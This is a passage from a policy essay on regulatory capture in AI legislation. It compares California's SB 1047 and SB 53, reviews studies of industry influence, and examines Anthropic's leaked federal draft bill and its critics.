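Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made a more serious error in his letter by understating the attorney general's power to sue, one of the bill's most important features. He told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". Three weeks later, Anthropic objected that the bill let the state seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Brookings agrees that before the August amendments the attorney general could sue over negligent safety practices alone.

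Lovely's *Lies and deception* goes further than Brookings and accuses Andreessen Horowitz of lying to protect its profits. The firm did make errors, but the evidence that it lied deliberately is weaker. Some of its claims rested on a strained reading of ambiguous drafting, and Brookings, unlike Lovely, does not treat the kill-switch objection as simply false. Lovely also shows how the claims spread. Li repeated the kill-switch claim, Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li, and OpenAI's letter cited Pelosi.

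### The charge turned on the advocates

Opponents have accused safety groups, as well as companies, of regulatory capture. In an essay on policymaking, Andreessen Horowitz argues that many of these groups talk about protecting the public while helping to entrench incumbents. The firm says that what looks like a popular movement is "often a well-funded effort to tilt the playing field against upstarts", and that it built its own political program for this reason.

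MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Wiener drafted SB 1047 with help from the Center for AI Safety, which had support from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker linked to the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The funding is public, and critics infer from these links that the groups were working for Anthropic's benefit.

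The history of SB 1047 makes it unlikely that the safety groups were a front for Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode sponsored the bill, which Anthropic declined to support in July 2024. Anthropic objected to its main enforcement provisions, including the new state agency and the power to penalize companies before any harm occurred. Grants to the safety groups may well explain why they were large enough to influence a state legislature, but industry money may equally explain the influence of industry groups.

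In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its restructuring, the company sent subpoenas to Encode and several other non-profits that had criticized it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that other groups had also opposed the restructuring, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53.

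A company can reasonably ask in court whether the person suing it is paying its critics, but it's harder to see what a state bill on safety plans had to do with Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety non-profit that OpenAI did not subpoena, said the company wanted to silence and intimidate its critics. He rejected the claim of a conspiracy led by Musk, noting that much of the safety community is very critical of Musk's AI company, xAI. Kwon's stated grounds were that the groups had taken the same side as Musk, which is weak evidence that he was directing them.

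### Critics with no stake in the leading labs

The opponents' best reply is that an objection can be valid no matter who raises it. The Assembly committee's 2024 analysis of SB 1047, for example, called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and tried to correct misconceptions about them, yet the committee accepted one of the California Chamber's main objections. The bill exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed the exemption.

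It also questioned a rule that kept the original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with computing power equal to nearly a third of the original threshold. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior begins to change after only 50 to 100 training examples, so someone else could alter a model substantially while the original developer remained responsible for it.

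Not all the criticism came from companies and investors. CalChamber (2024) describes a statement by researchers who warned that the bill would discourage open-source releases and so damage research. They also called the forecasting of AI risks unscientific. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had worked with Wiener on the bill but still feared that it would speed up the concentration of AI in a few large companies. Democratic members of California's congressional delegation acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill, but wrote in an August 2024 letter to the Assembly's speaker that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

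Some academic critics had financial ties to the industry. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that Li's institute at Stanford receives money from Google and IBM. Lovely reports that Li attacked the bill without disclosing that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Like the safety groups' grants, these ties show only a possible motive.

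The worry about open-source AI is still partly valid after Brookings' corrections. People can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights was itself a failure to take reasonable care. Brookings accepts that the bill would have made open releases harder in this way, but says existing negligence law may already impose a similar duty.

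## The case that companies capture AI rules by weakening them

Many critics of the AI industry think companies are more likely to weaken rules, which is called corrosive capture, than to shape them to keep rivals out. Like Sacks, these critics distrust bills that AI companies support. They expect those bills to contain voluntary standards, special treatment and clauses that override stronger laws.

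AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* gives an example from 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the federal AI Safety Institute on testing their models, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was letting the industry's own experts lead. In the same period, much of the industry fought SB 1047, whose binding requirements covered only a narrow class of models. A company that welcomes voluntary tests but opposes compulsory ones may want weak rules, or it may honestly think the tests aren't ready to be written into law.

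### What policy experts feared

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), four researchers at RAND and Harvard interviewed people who work on AI policy about regulatory capture. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including one with a group. One interview was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of those ten were in Europe. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

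The interview study counted a policy as captured if it went against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. This definition is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's because it doesn't require intent. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions written for particular companies, and rules that moved duties from model developers to the businesses that use their models. One European interviewee described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold.

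Interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the debate as a race with China, or offer their own safety policies as the template for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research centers and supply computing power that universities lack |
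| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and training data, and publicize flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to the people who build AI and like to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events jointly with news outlets |

Agenda-setting can work before anyone drafts a bill. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. The companies know the details better and produce most of the data, so legislators tend to lose these arguments. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time.

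Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One thought that AI developers had no reason to build legal barriers yet because they hadn't turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable argument about the frontier. The third, the former staffer, suggested that large companies may want to put their existing practices into law so that their competitors have to match them.

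These results show what a group of informed people believed, and Wei and colleagues are careful not to overstate them. The sample wasn't random, and the questions covered only harmful influence by companies. The interviewer also showed each expert a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how many bills it changed. The sample included no current employees of AI developers, so nobody could describe from the inside what the companies were trying to achieve.

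Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They also disagreed about what the policy was for. Between them they named 14 public-interest goals of regulation, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature and counterproductive while a rule is under debate.

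### Safety tests and public comments

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work itself to influence the law. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks between avoidance mechanisms, which put conduct beyond the reach of existing law, and change mechanisms, which influence future law. A messaging service uses an avoidance mechanism when it encrypts messages so that it cannot read them, which saves the cost of handing them to investigators. Wu's change mechanism was lobbying, but Yew and Judge also include open-source releases, safety evaluations and techniques for aligning models with human wishes.

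Evaluations are their most relevant example. OpenAI told the federal government in 2023 that methods for assessing AI risks were "nascent" and that the government should help them mature. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic used the same point as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If legislators accept this, they leave the tests to the people who know most about them, most of whom work for the companies. The companies then promise to add safeguards if a model reaches some level of danger, and those promises become the starting point for regulation.

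Yew and Judge show that safety work can benefit a company politically. They do not argue that the tests are useless. The companies may also have been right that the science was immature, in which case a test written into law in 2024 could be obsolete by now. Showing capture would require a case where legislators gave up a binding requirement because a company had offered a voluntary one, and that evidence is missing.

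News articles about a company's tactics also rarely reveal whether the tactics changed a law. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* summarizes a search of articles about major AI events that identified 27 known patterns of corporate capture, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The list is useful for knowing what to look for.

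The best quantitative evidence concerns a narrower channel, written comments to federal agencies. One theory holds that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments on AI fit that theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, extracted the sources each cited, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

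Businesses cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Businesses were also not unusual in citing themselves. Of the 779 organizations that commented, 38 produced more than half of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

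Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not a way to capture regulators with information. Likewise, only one expert in the interviews mentioned overloading officials with material. But the study provides little evidence about capture by other means. It counted citations and could not measure whether any of them changed a rule, partly because many of the proposals had not led to one. Its business category also included all kinds of firms, not just AI developers. A company that can get a private meeting with an official also has less need to write a well-sourced public comment.

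### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. The draft turned Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a set of policy proposals from June, into bill text, and it gives a rare view of what one company asked for in private. Some of the angriest responses came from safety advocates who had sided with Anthropic in earlier fights.

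Under the draft, independent evaluators would assess the labs and their frontier models. They would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own qualifications, and the department could not set standards for them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators would still know that a lab could replace them with someone more lenient next time. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

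The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack likely to cause $900 million in damage and injure 40 people would fall below both limits.

Even above those limits, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin, who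 said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic's draft would also have preempted state frontier laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the state had already rewritten to resemble SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, did much the same, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for what counts as a safe model either, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so fast.

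Hashim also praised the draft for its provisions on how companies should secure their systems and for dealing, unlike the FRONTIER Act, with models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. These provisions would have put real duties on Anthropic, so the draft was not simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

Critics disagree more about why Anthropic wrote the draft bill than about what it says. Hashim thinks it reads like business interests winning out over safety, and like a company seeking protection after the executive branch had targeted it. The desire for protection is partly a public concern too, because officials who can halt a model at will can use that threat to punish a company they dislike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the danger of abuse seriously but wants the government to be able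 to take a dangerous model down first, with a quick court challenge afterwards.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He agreed that the bar for blocking could not be so high that the government never used the power, but he promised no particular change. He compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

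Anthropic has described its draft legislative text in ways that are hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) records that in October a spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the company's AI framework and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". On December 7 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that it was not quite a formal bill, and that he had not read it. He said his team had gone beyond what he intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He accepted responsibility and agreed that the preemption clause was too broad.

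Amodei's statement also contained evidence against the charge that Anthropic works to weaken rules. As the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he said that after SB 53 passed, the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had helped Illinois pass the strongest law in the country. Safety advocates had taken the draft as evidence that Anthropic wants rules too weak to bind it, but many readers took it as evidence that the company wants rules strong enough to exclude others. One asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws, and accused him of trying to control who can develop AI.

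By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the leak is better evidence than a company's motives or public statements, because it contains the exact words Anthropic proposed. But no legislator introduced the draft, and the main bills before Congress in early December would leave stronger state laws in place. The leak is evidence of an attempt to obtain favorable terms, but no captured law resulted. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, the degree of capture would have depended on the powers the government already has. Hashim and Calvin think the draft might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Cimino said the draft left the government's national security powers and export controls unchanged, although Stanciuc reports that it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model.

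### Liability and antitrust instead of a new regime

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who writes about corruption and monopoly, would reject the whole approach. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), published three weeks before the leak, she objects to three things AI companies have sought: immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and preemption of state law. Each would replace existing law with a new regime, which she thinks is far easier for an industry to control. She blames money, a poor understanding of law, and habits left over from the early internet, when Congress gave online platforms broad immunity for what their users posted.

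Teachout's alternative starts with liability. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, investors will be reluctant to fund a product that could cause a lot of it. Lawsuits can also bring out information that regulators missed, as they did when drug makers had to disclose risks. She wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to enforce the law too, so that an industry that captured the federal government would still face other enforcers. She doesn't oppose new safety laws, as long as they add to the existing ones.

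Having many enforcers is a good way to prevent capture, but liability is less effective at preventing catastrophe. A company worth $200 billion can't pay for $1 trillion in damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it from only part of the harm it might do. Investors have also kept funding companies whose leaders warn of disaster. Teachout could reply that investors do so because legislators and courts have let liability law grow too weak. She also treats the industry's requests as a single program, but Cimino says Anthropic's draft preserved liability under state common law.

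Teachout and the critics of Anthropic's draft want slightly different things. She distrusts a special regulator for AI, while Hashim complains that the draft would have given the Commerce Department too little power. They and Sacks all agree that a company's support for a bill is a reason to read it closely. Erickson, who is on the right, prefers liability and opposes an antitrust exemption, as Teachout does.

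These critics could together defeat a bill that an AI company supports, but they would struggle to agree on a replacement. Removing preemption from a federal bill would meet one of Teachout's main objections, but it would leave in place the state laws that Sacks accuses Anthropic of promoting. Giving a federal agency the power to set binding standards would answer Hashim's complaint about rigidity, but it would create the approval process that Sacks calls a DMV for AI.

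## Did the accusation change what could pass? California's two bills compared

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, so comparing them is the closest thing we have to a test of whether the capture accusation changed what legislators could pass. It is a rough test, because the technology, federal politics and the companies' own safety policies also changed during that year. The drafting history suggests that the accusation affected which companies the rules covered more than how strict the rules were or whether they passed.

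### What legislators changed in SB 1047

The California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. Most of the important amendments came later, in June and August 2024.

By early June Wiener had added a cost test to protect start-ups. The bill would cover a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. Computing gets cheaper, so a threshold measured only in operations reaches smaller companies every year. Suppose a training run just above the operations threshold costs $120 million. If prices halve, a start-up could do the same run for $60 million, and the cost test would exempt the model.

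But the $60 million model would be just as capable as the $120 million one, and possibly just as dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this problem in June 2024. It proposed letting a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but it left the $100 million figure for legislators to change.

The bill exempted "derivative" models, meaning copies and modified versions of existing models, from most of its duties. Chamber of Progress, the trade association that said the bill would entrench incumbents, argued that this exemption favored the incumbents' models and anything built on them, so fewer companies would train new models. The argument is logical, but it applied to very few companies. A start-up that spent less than $100 million on training its own model had no duties either, so only one that spent more would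 have had a legal reason to build on an incumbent's model instead.

Open-source developers were more worried about the duty to be able to shut a model down. The June 5 text excluded models released under certain kinds of license, which was meant to reassure them, but the California Chamber of Commerce found the wording needlessly hard to interpret. The committee replaced this exclusion with a simpler limit, under which the duty covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them. In August, legislators extended that limit to the original model.

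Some of the June amendments went against the bill's critics. The committee made third-party audits, previously optional, compulsory from 2028. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the derivative exemption for the copy. Finally, it changed the threshold at which a company that fine-tuned someone else's model became responsible for it, from 25 percent of the computing used to train the original to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. This made little difference for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but for one trained with ten times as many, it lowered the threshold from 2.5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, which could have covered more companies that adapt other people's models.

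Wiener's August 15 amendments made larger concessions. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed them with the reason for each. According to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the main ones were these:

- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties as a developer, and no agency could change that figure. The stated purpose was to protect open-source development.
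- The Frontier Model Division disappeared from the bill, because critics worried about "excessive institutional overhead". An existing agency took over its main tasks, under a board that grew from five members to nine.
- The attorney general could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance".

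The $10 million floor would have mattered more in later years than in 2024. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $30 million, so the computing threshold already exempted anyone who spent less than that. The floor would have protected small developers if computing prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, or if the state had lowered the computing threshold.

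Calvin credits these changes to unnamed "stakeholders" and never mentions Anthropic. But the fine-tuning floor, the removal of the new division, the limit on penalties and the removal of the perjury clause all match requests in Anthropic's July letter. The fine-tuning floor also helped open-source developers and small companies, while the other three mainly helped companies the bill still covered. Anthropic did not get everything it asked for, since Calvin's list includes no general ban on lowering the thresholds.

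Not all of the amendments weakened the bill. Wiener added penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. Since there was no longer a Frontier Model Division to receive their safety plans, developers would have to publish redacted versions and give the attorney general the full ones on request. Wiener's bill therefore already required disclosure, which became the basis of SB 53, before Newsom asked any experts for advice.

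The concessions to small developers also conflicted with one version of the capture complaint. Chamber of Progress had objected that the bill treated derivative models more leniently than new ones, and the $10 million floor widened that difference. Legislators could not satisfy both those who fine-tuned incumbents' models and those who wanted more companies to train their own.

Another deletion is hard to reconcile with a concern about monopoly. The June text would have required developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices, and would have banned them from using price or access to discriminate unlawfully or suppress competition. This was the bill's most direct attempt to limit the market power of incumbents. Wiener removed it in August after both start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. The start-ups may have been right that it would work badly, for example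 by preventing them from negotiating discounts. Either way, some start-ups did not want this protection from the state.

### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

As of June 2024, about 40 organizations had registered support for the bill, including AI safety groups, a statewide council of the Service Employees International Union, and several small AI companies such as Elicit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said it would support the bill if legislators amended it.

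Another 21 groups opposed the bill, two of them unless legislators amended it. The 21 included the National Federation of Independent Business and the Coalition of Small and Disabled Veteran Businesses, though few of the companies such groups represent could have spent $100 million on training a model. The California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association also opposed it, though their industries had even less to do with frontier AI. Some of these groups may have signed out of solidarity with the California Chamber of Commerce, which wrote on behalf of a coalition. Their opposition is weak evidence of how the bill would have affected AI start-ups.

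### The veto

The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of August. *Los Angeles Times' Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley (2024)* reports that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could hold them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have had to be able to turn those models off.

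In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill was too narrow. By regulating only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He did not say that the bill would protect incumbents, and he did not mention start-ups, open-source developers or competition.

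Opponents had said that a broad bill would crush small developers, so Wiener had limited his to models that cost more than $100 million and promised that the state could not lower that figure without new legislation. Newsom then criticized the bill for leaving out small models, but covering them would have confirmed the opponents' original complaint.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky. The closest match in the committee's file is the California Chamber's complaint that the bill regulated the technology rather than its high-risk applications. On this point, the veto message resembled an ordinary business objection much more than the capture accusation.

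The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked this reasoning in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that a state can't enforce restrictions on the use of dangerous systems if it has let companies develop them unsafely. The objection is strongest for a model that someone has stolen or released openly, since a user who intends to cause a disaster won't obey a rule about permitted uses. It is weaker for hospitals or banks, which regulators already supervise.

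Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state had a role in regulating AI's national security risks. OpenAI had argued that frontier models were a federal matter, but Newsom answered that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence and science.

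### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final report in June.

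The experts recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose their safety practices and test results, developers would report serious incidents to the government, and outside evaluators would check what the companies said. The experts argued that companies should not be the only ones to know about a product's dangers, citing the tobacco industry, which had concealed its own research on cancer. They thought a computing threshold was most useful as an easy first filter, and they cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size.

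Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. The Senate had already passed a version 37–0, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the final law because it came before his July 8 amendments. The text that reached the Assembly privacy committee in July covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

The committee added a revenue threshold, so a company would now count as a "large developer" only if it also had annual revenue above $100 million. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says the change was meant to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups" and notes that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. The provision spared smaller rivals from duties that Anthropic would have to meet, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the entry-barrier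 charge were right, though a critic could take the matching figure as a sign that an incumbent was writing the law.

At the same time, the committee made the bill stricter for large developers. It added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give a market for auditors time to develop. The bill would also have made companies disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, but would not have required them to have that ability. By September, the disclosure requirement was no longer in the committee's summary of the bill.

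Legislators then narrowed the bill again "to address opposition concerns", according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. They raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also took away the attorney general's power to change which companies the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology would send the legislature recommended changes every year. Whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors, so an outside tester who found a problem would not be protected.

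The table compares the bill that Newsom vetoed with the one he signed.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train; fine-tuning that costs at least $10 million | Basic duties for any developer of a model above 10^26 operations; full duties if it also has over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and follow a written safety plan | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
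| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No requirement |
| Audits | Compulsory | Not compulsory; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

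A start-up that has raised $1 billion, spends $150 million on training a frontier model and earns $40 million a year would have had the same duties as Google under SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill's $100 million cost test failed to protect this kind of company. Under SB 53, the start-up's main routine duty is to publish a short report of basic facts such as the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must also report serious incidents and must not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

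For large companies, the biggest change was in what happens when something goes wrong. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, a company mostly sets its own standards, and the state can penalize it for failing to publish or follow them, or for failing to report an incident. The maximum penalty under SB 1047 for a model with $1 billion in training costs would have been $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53 it is $1 million, which is 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

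In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies, but it had declined to endorse SB 1047, which also exempted small developers. This suggests the lighter duties mattered more to the company than the narrower coverage.

The opposition was smaller too. By September 2025 nine groups were on record against SB 53, four of which would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill. More than 50 supported it, including the University of California, the state's labor federation and several children's safety groups. The small-business associations that had opposed SB 1047 were no longer among the opponents. The revenue test may have satisfied them, but most of the Chamber's 2024 coalition was also absent, including groups like the land title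 association that had no obvious interest in the test.

### Weighing the explanations

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the 2024 bill, that it regulated only the largest models, cannot explain why he signed SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its full duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the same objection applies. The trade associations made this point in their July letter to the legislature, which quoted the veto message.

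Newsom's consistency can be partly defended. When the committee analyzed SB 1047 in June 2024, the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing set as the bill's threshold, so it would have covered no existing model. A year later, a draft of SB 53 described the same threshold as capturing the current frontier. A false sense of security may also be less of a danger when a law promises the public only information. But neither point addresses his concern about small, specialized models, which SB 53 does not regulate.

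Lobbying by large companies explains more of the difference between the bills than the accusation does. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and SB 53 placed much lighter requirements on them. The amendments to SB 53 also closely match the trade associations' requests. In July 2025 the California Chamber and its allies asked legislators to take contractors out of the whistleblower rules, limit the attorney general's power to redefine the law's scope, require proof of intent before punishing false statements, simplify the definitions of dangerous events, and require less detailed reports. By September legislators had granted most of these requests. On false statements, they added only an exception for those made reasonably and in good faith. They did not grant the 60 days the groups wanted for correcting violations.

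The trade associations also lost the argument about size. They had asked for a law based on a model's risk rather than the developer's resources, but legislators raised the revenue threshold fivefold. This helps separate two kinds of influence, because legislators moved toward the associations on what large companies had to do but away from them on whether small developers should be exempt.

The looser requirements are hard to explain as help for start-ups. The abandoned audits would have applied only to large developers, and so does the $1 million penalty. Once the revenue threshold was $500 million, companies below it were exempt from both, so cutting the penalty and dropping the audits helped only companies above it. The charge that companies weaken rules fits these changes much better than the charge that they use rules to keep rivals out. Some of the changes may still have been sensible,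 since even supporters of audits admitted in 2025 that there were few qualified auditors.

The influence of members of Congress is hard to assess. In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom that they would support a veto. Their letter and Nancy Pelosi's criticism of the bill may have made the veto politically easier. Newsom cited neither in his veto message, and he rejected the argument that only the federal government should address these risks.

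The effect of the governor's ambitions is even harder to assess. Many people expected Newsom to run for president. A candidate might want to avoid angering wealthy technology donors, but might also want credit for a national model of AI regulation, which is how he presented SB 53. His ambitions were much the same in both years, so they can explain his different decisions only in combination with something that changed, such as the weaker opposition to the second bill.

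Newsom (2025) credited the experts in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, calling their report a roadmap and saying that the law built on it. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), the group's three leaders said that SB 53 "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined. The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign the bill a year after vetoing one by the same author, and it can explain why the law centers on disclosure and incident reports.

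The experts' advice cannot explain the final law's revenue test or its lack of audits, because they had cautioned against thresholds based on company size and called outside assessment essential. Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's office had some part in the text, but he did not say which provisions it changed.

The evidence links five changes fairly well to the capture accusation, or more precisely to the claim that safety rules would crush start-ups and open-source developers: the $100 million cost test, the limit on the shutdown duty, the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, the creation of SB 53's revenue test, and the later increase in that test. Each change spared the developers whom critics said the bill would hurt, and Wiener, a sponsor or the committee gave that as the reason for most of the changes. The link is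 least certain for the increase in the revenue test to $500 million, because the committee listed it among several concessions to opponents without saying who had asked for it. An opposition letter in July had complained about the burden on start-ups, while the trade associations wanted no size threshold at all.

The revenue test is the best evidence that the accusation mattered, because legislators adopted it even though both the experts and the main business coalition had argued against rules of that kind. But legislators often exempt small companies from expensive rules, and they might have done so here even if nobody had mentioned regulatory capture. The committee explained the test only by saying that the duties would be too heavy for a small company, and did not mention incumbents protecting themselves.

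## Do size thresholds answer the accusation?

New York and Illinois copied California's $500 million revenue test within a year of its adoption. In July 2026 the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act proposed federal thresholds that also count what a company spends on AI. One of them, Representative Scott Franklin, told Ripon Advance (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*) that the bill was aimed at a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". The thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups, but not the few that train frontier models, which are the most likely to challenge the incumbents.

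### From computing power to company size

President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold by training compute alone, at 10^26 operations. Legislators have since added tests based on what a model's computing costs, what its developer earns, and what the developer spends on AI. The definitions below come from the texts of the bills: the copies of *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) and its replacement, *S. 8828*; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July.

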